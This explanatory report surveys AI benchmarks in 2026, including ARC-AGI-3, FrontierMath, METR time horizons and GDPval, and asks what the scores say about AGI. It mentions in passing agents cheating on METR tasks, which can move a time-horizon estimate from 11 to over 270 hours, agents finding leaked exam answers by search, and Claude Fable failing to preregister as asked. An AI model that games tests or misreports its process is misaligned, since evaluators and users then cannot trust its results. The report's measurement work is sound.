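ARC Prize's own statements support giving Astra more credit. When it released the human data, it wrote that AGI "is here when a system can learn like a human" and presented the data as evidence that AGI had not arrived. High scores should count at least somewhat towards AGI if low scores counted against it. ARC Prize also made the specific prediction that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games. That prediction failed within months, when Astra with the Provider Adapter took an average of about 52 per cent fewer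 actions per level than the human baseline.

ARC Prize said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it didn't invent that condition after Astra passed. But it didn't say what result would be enough. The most reasonable reading is that Astra has removed one strong argument against current systems being general, which is that they can't learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. Other arguments, such as the lack of lasting memory, remain.

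It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond this style of game. Opus 5 made the first major jump in scores, and Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On one game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than its predecessor. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad game could be a lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that it had improved overall, but far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Training on similar games may explain part of the rise in scores, but probably not all of it. Witness results for the November models would be more informative than another score near 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

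For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. A test of self-improvement would be much more relevant to the singularity than any puzzle game, but it would also be harder to build. Very few people can improve an AI system, so ARC Prize could no longer get its human baseline from members of the public, as it can with unfamiliar games that most people can make a fair attempt at in a few minutes.

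## Testing expert knowledge and original research

Few people could answer even one question on the hardest academic tests for AI. The best known are Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, and FrontierMath, which covers only mathematics. Models have solved almost all FrontierMath problems, so evaluators now also use problems that nobody has solved and combine many benchmarks into one scale.

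### Humanity's Last Exam

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. Specialists around the world wrote its 2,500 questions. Each question has one known answer that is easy to verify but hard to find with a quick web search. The questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, so software can grade the responses.

The organisers tried draft questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best model tested at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3 per cent. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4 per cent. Human experts score around 90 per cent in their own fields, though no single person could do that across the whole exam.

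Progress then slowed. With tools such as web search, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7 per cent in April, and the best score OpenAI listed in September was 65.0 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.1. The remaining questions may be harder. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, which would keep even a perfect model below 100 per cent.

Tools also make the scores harder to interpret. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, so an agent might find an answer instead of working it out. Some developers filter their agents' searches to prevent this.

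### FrontierMath

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its 338 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 contains 43 research-level problems. Epoch AI has published only twelve problems, which keeps the answers to the rest off the web, and it normally reports scores on the unpublished ones.

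The model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. If it has used 660,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) without answering, it must submit an answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The grading ignores the reasoning, so a model can earn the point for an answer it couldn't prove.

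OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, which raises the suspicion that this access helps its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* tests this. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those that it couldn't. On the lower tiers, OpenAI can see all the problems but not all the solutions. There the model solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access raised the score.

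Mistakes in the benchmark mattered more. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42 per cent of the problems after a review that used AI to flag possible errors. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The table shows how Tier 4 scores rose before and after the correction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
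| June | GPT-5.5 | About 75% | Corrected |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

Part of the jump between March and June probably came from the corrections, because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the official one is wrong. But the rise was too large for that to be the main cause. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) adds that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 per cent early in the year. Astra's exact score was 97.6 per cent, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Tier 4 is therefore saturated, since a better model could solve only one more problem.

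### Replacing exams with unsolved problems

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in May 2026 that the classic reasoning benchmark was finished. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, he thinks a useful new test has to do without at least one of four features: a text-only format, short length, easy grading, and human experts who outperform AI. Unsolved problems lack the last feature, since no expert has the answer.

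Grading is still possible because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions a specially written program can check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are far too many possible grids to search.

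Many problems need a proof instead of an object like this grid. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all stated in Lean and unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Because the list and the budget are public in advance, a developer can't report its successes and leave out its failures.

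### The mathematical record of 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt about the hardest problem AI could solve. In an answer that was soon out of date, he said he thought gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a good baseline for what to expect, though AI had also helped to resolve a few open problems.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős proposed in 1946 that if you place points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that a week later human researchers adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is good evidence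 that the model produced a useful idea as well as an answer.

Some of these results were also inexpensive to produce. On August 1, OpenAI published ten advances that an early version of Astra had made on long-standing problems. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000.

On October 6, OpenAI made its largest release, 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the manuscripts claim solutions or progress on 372 of them. It also reports that the computing used was equivalent to about three hours of work per solution. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

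These figures imply a success rate of about 9 per cent, but this is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the problems and hasn't disclosed which ones the model failed to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 problems came with code that a computer can check. People have to check the rest, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. One of the best results greatly narrowed where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis could be, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal".

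On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, all of this function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

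No one could have read that in a day, but two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof on November 21. They had to rule out two ways a computer-checked proof can mislead. The code might prove a slightly different theorem, so they used two independent tools to confirm that the statement matched the library's version of the hypothesis. The checking software might also have a bug, so they ran several separate checkers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

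Alpöge directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics beyond his expertise. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard was delighted to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had supplied the proof. He also pointed out that mathematicians do not yet understand the whole argument.

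### Counting the solved problems

Famous cases can mislead because companies publicise their successes. The LessWrong writer djbinder took a more systematic approach in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

This method's main strength is that no AI company chose the list. One weakness is that mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard or important it is. The count also includes everything resolved during those months, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed to each solution. But neither weakness could plausibly explain such a large change in the rate.

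One common objection is that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which may need more searching than insight. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that it "tells us essentially nothing" because machines are good at checking many polynomials. Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, thought Claude was very unlikely to have found it by brute force. djbinder's figures also count against the objection. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

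A better objection is that research involves more than solving the problems people already have. In September, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The unit distance result is a counterexample to the warning about techniques. The warning about questions is harder to answer, because people chose the problems in all the cases above. These cases show that AI can do original work when given a well-posed question, but they are much weaker evidence that it can decide which questions are worth asking.

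### When checking takes a laboratory

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check the work, both during training and when a model discards its own failed attempts. In most sciences, checking is slower and more expensive.

Protein design is a good contrast. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI describes using its general-purpose GPT-6 models to design proteins that bind to chosen target molecules. Specialised biology models, which usually do this work, only helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and UA.News reports that about 11 per cent of the designs worked.

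That rate is close to the 9 per cent in OpenAI's October mathematics release, but the successes differ greatly in value. A correct proof is a finished result, while a protein that binds to its target might still be toxic, break down in the body or have no useful effect, and researchers would need years of further experiments to find out. A failed protein also costs more than a failed proof, because someone has to make and test it, whereas the proof uses only computing time.

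The protein result shows that the ability isn't confined to mathematics. But it is only weak evidence about fields where even laboratory experiments can't settle questions, such as whether a policy was wise or a novel is good. Models could be excellent or poor at such work, and we couldn't find out which from a benchmark with an answer key.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

The other response to saturation is to combine benchmarks, so that harder ones are still useful when easier ones no longer are. This also helps when tests rank models differently. In OpenAI's September figures, Astra scored 10 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 8 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam.

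A simple average wouldn't work well, because developers don't run every model on every benchmark. A model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than a stronger one tested on hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. It uses 41 benchmarks and a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

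$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Suppose that there are three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1, and that model A has a capability of 130.

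1. A scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130.
2. Model B scores 73 per cent on the easy benchmark. By the formula, this puts B about 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 140.
3. B scores only 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is about 10 points above B, at 150.
4. Model C scores 73 per cent on the hard benchmark, which puts C at 160.

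A and C were not tested on the same benchmark, but B was tested on both benchmarks, so the scale can compare A with C. It also predicts that C would score about 95 per cent on the easy benchmark. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

The same improvement in a model can look like a breakthrough on one benchmark and steady progress on another, because benchmarks differ in slope. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

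### Current scores and what they leave out

In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record days later, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The ECI has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length appeared. Models without it improved by only 6 points a year. Starting from o1-mini's score of 136.6, the faster trend would have reached about 167 by early November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of it.

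This could be an early sign of acceleration, but it is weak evidence. Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November, probably because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale when it adds data. A similar shift may account for part of Fable 5.2's lead. A leading model's score is also uncertain by about 3 points either way. Several more releases above the old trend would be much more convincing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect such accelerations, including any caused by AI automating AI research.

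Like any single total, the ECI can hide how uneven a model's abilities are. In September, Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics but 164 on its index for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The ECI also has no score that represents human ability, so it can show how fast models are improving but not how far they are from AGI. It reflects only the benchmarks that go into it, which are mostly tests with answers that are easy to grade.

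### Whether success in checkable fields counts toward generality

There is a good case that it does, because the models behind several of these results are general-purpose, unlike Deep Blue. OpenAI's October results covered areas from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, and most needed no problem-specific instructions. Ordinary researchers also find the models useful. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial research contribution.

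The case against is that developers can train models most intensively where software can grade the answers. Success in mathematics might therefore reflect this training and not carry over to fields without such a grader. The same models are much less impressive at some ordinary work. They fail nearly half the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while few people who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would do so badly. Gemini 4 Carbon led the test in November with 53.9 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

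Both arguments are partly right. Expert-level mathematics is strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat their training data, and the protein designs suggest that some of this ability transfers to other fields. But a system could keep solving famous problems without becoming reliable at everyday work, so these results shouldn't count for much on their own under definitions of AGI that require breadth.

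They may matter more for AI research, which resembles mathematics in some ways and biology in others. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs faster. But testing whether a new training method still works on a frontier model can take weeks and a large share of a company's computing power, and a proof checker can't replace that experiment.

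## Measuring how long and how valuable a system's work is

AI research projects can last for months, so a system that took them over would have to finish long jobs as well as answer hard questions. METR, the Berkeley group that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A two-hour time horizon means that the system can complete tasks as hard as those that take a skilled person two hours, at that success rate. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people.

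### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set has 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
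3. It runs the agent six times on each task, within limits on time and tokens.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
6. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

The curve has much the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with task length in place of a benchmark's difficulty:

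$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how much that chance falls each time the task doubles in length.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, is a convenient example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The longer time is about 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.4 doublings, which makes $\beta$ about 0.41. The formula then gives these predictions:

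| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model still has a fair chance on a 16-hour task but isn't fully reliable on short ones. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent success gives a time horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is only an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

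Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of current AI. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the trend. The threshold still matters a lot to anyone who wants to use the system.

METR found that repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent, so trying again only partly makes up for a system's unreliability. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97 per cent of the time. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third, and only if someone can recognise the successful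 attempt.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks. The table shows the doubling times before and after the revision.

| Period of model releases | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
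|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The revised figure since 2019 still uses the original estimates for the three oldest models.)

Doubling times are shorter for recent models, as one would expect early in an intelligence explosion. But the periods overlap, and the most recent one contains few models. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The revision cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made progress look faster although neither model had changed. Developers also began training models to reason at length during this period, which could have raised the growth rate even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

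METR also tested whether the trend looks like a finite-time singularity by fitting a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite time. This curve fitted the data worse than a steady exponential. The comparison only covered models released up to March 2025, so it can't rule out a later change.

In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The fix lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20 per cent drop equals about six weeks of progress, so the fix had little effect on the trend.

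### Why the measure ran out

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so success or failure on one or two of them can change the estimate greatly.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump over earlier models might have been a statistical artefact. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

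The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Better data would be expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and models might be able to do the tasks before the timing was finished.

For newer models, METR has published much less certain numbers, or none. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and said neither figure was robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report for METR on public models, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

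Forecasters have tried to fill the gap by extrapolating from other scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that the 80 per cent time horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. Since the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, this implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That may be right, but nobody has confirmed it on tasks of that length.

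### The same measure on real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of the differences: software scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because a model that can't finish a tidy eight-hour task is unlikely to finish a messy one. Success on the tidy task is much weaker evidence that the model can finish the messy one.

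OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a useful comparison from inside an AI company. It estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own, according to how long the work would have taken a person:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures suggest a 50 per cent time horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks in May. Naam finds a bigger gap at 80 per cent success. He estimates a real-work horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and about nine minutes for Google. The horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

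Part of the gap arises because METR times people who have never seen the project, whereas a researcher who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours could take one hour inside OpenAI. If the difference is tenfold, Naam's other explanation, that real work is messier, has to account for only a factor of three or four.

Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast. His evidence concerns 80 per cent success between June and October, and he compares it with very aggressive forecasts. OpenAI's table shows faster progress at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. The horizon at that success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's original trend.

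Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length, even among tasks from one industry and mostly from the same few jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that required writing the code that runs finished models for users.

### Comparing cost instead of time

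A system that can finish a long task may still not be worth using if its computing costs more than a person's time. METR's newer measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500, to make training 1 per cent faster. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

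This is a demanding test because volunteers had already made training more than 20 times faster and used up the easy improvements. The human cost is also very uncertain, since it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The method is still promising because it counts partial progress, includes the cost of experiments, and provides harder tasks as long as further improvement is possible.

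### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) tests whether AI can produce work as good as a professional's. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and nurses, from nine sectors that each make up more than 5 per cent of the US economy. These are the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan. A typical task takes a person about seven hours.

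Other professionals from the same occupation judge the model's work against a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work as better or equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in September 2025, at 47.6 per cent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

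*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, gave a very different picture. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and the mean was about 29. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

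The difference remains when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in 38.8 per cent of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects. Much of the gap probably comes from the type of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models do well. Many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, where an agent has to use specialist software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. Failures included corrupted files and videos that lasted a few seconds when the client had asked for several minutes.

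The standard of success matters too. A GDPval grader chooses between two pieces of work, and the model can win with a well-written report that has a small gap. A freelance project often needs several files that fit together, and a client may reject the whole delivery because one part is missing. GDPval's tasks also come with a precise brief and the relevant files, so someone has already decided what needs doing.

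The Remote Labor Index result of 2.5 per cent is too old to show what the models of December 2026 can do. It comes from agents of October 2025, which predate most of the improvements in this field. GDPval-AA, the version on which GPT-6 Astra ranked below its predecessor, is more current, but it compares models with one another, so a high rank doesn't show that a model is better than a professional.

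More recently, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though the two models in the title have the highest ECI scores. Epoch AI is one small research organisation with its own standards, but its managers know what good work looks like in their organisation, which a grader who sees two anonymous files may not.

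### Why faster coding may not bring as much more software

If AI makes a task cheaper, companies don't necessarily get more of the results they wanted from it. Programming is the best place to look for this effect because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of pull requests per developer does double. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before accepting.) If the share of changes the firm later reverses doesn't rise, the extra code is probably not much worse than the old code.

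That would be a real gain, but pull requests are close to what management asked for in this example. Developers under such an order can split one change into two or take on small jobs nobody had thought worth doing. A low reversal rate would show that the changes didn't cause obvious trouble, but not that customers wanted them.

Releases of finished software would be a better measure, especially if the firm also counted how many people download them. The number of releases could grow much more slowly than the amount of code, because coding is only one stage of making software.

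A large improvement in one stage of a project can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed to produce a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes the coding three times as fast and changes nothing else, the team will produce about 29 per cent more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 50 per cent. The one-third share is invented, and a simple count of releases would miss any increase in their size.

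Any such gap should shrink if agents take over reviewing and testing, or if firms reorganise around them. It could persist if the slowest stage is finding something people want.

### One professor's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 several large jobs before its release in November 2026. A trial like this is useful for showing where a person still had to step in, but it can't measure a success rate, because one person chose the tasks and judged the results.

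The technical work needed the least help. Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt.

Mollick then asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would use public agendas from 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. Mollick said he would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would pay without getting good value, so the trial didn't test whether Fable could run the business. He thought a real attempt would need a few hours of human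 work each week.

Taste was a clearer weakness. Fable rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors in the final version. But the first draft was accurate and dull, and the second was a childish game. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but hadn't noticed any of them on its own.

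The job most relevant to AI research was writing an original academic paper. Fable chose a question, found the data and estimated that company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable as it stood. It was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly fixing the methods before seeing the results. Fable did not do this, and it wrote some of its plans after it had earlier results.

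Mollick spent less than an hour on work that he thought would have taken a person months. But no human had fully checked the 182-page paper, which would take far longer than an hour. People may therefore have to spend some of the time that AI saves them checking whether its work is good.

### Comparing the evidence with OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. GDPval provides the best evidence that current systems meet this definition. If professionals rate a model's work at least as highly as an expert's in 83 per cent of comparisons, the model is competitive at a wide range of well-specified office tasks. But that figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the model outperforms people. GDPval also excludes most manual occupations, which may or may not count under the charter.

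Autonomy is the harder requirement. In GDPval, a person defines each task and supplies the files, and in Mollick's trial, a person noticed what was wrong. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and Epoch AI's managers wouldn't have accepted any of the six models as an employee. The public models of December 2026 therefore probably don't meet the charter's definition, even if that definition covers only computer work.

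A much better result on the Remote Labor Index would weaken this conclusion, especially if agents completed most of the projects without help. Evidence from companies would matter even more. If AI systems were outperforming people at most paid work, firms should be able to hand over whole jobs and stop checking the results, and the number of software releases that people use should be growing about as fast as the amount of code.

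## Checking what a benchmark score shows

A benchmark score depends on the software, the settings, the answer key and the human comparison, as well as on the model. There are six things to check about any reported score: who ran the test and how, whether the model had seen the material before, whether it cheated, whether it gets the same question right every time, who the humans in the baseline were, and whether the test measures the ability it is named for. The true figure may be higher or lower than the reported one, because poor settings understate a model's ability and careful tuning exaggerates it.

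### Who ran the test, and whether the number changed

A score means little without the exact model version, the reasoning level, the harness, the number of attempts and the date. If the developer ran the test itself, it helps to look for an outside result and for older copies of the page reporting the score.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra is a good example. Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies and found that OpenAI had altered five metrics after publication. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes these changes:

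| Score | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (a hacking test) | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Two Anthropic scores, HealthBench Professional | Not given | Both rose |

The FrontierMath figures match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the 41 private problems of Tier 4. Astra solved 40, so a change of four problems was enough to double its lead. The higher ExploitBench score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, so customers can learn little from it about the product they can use.

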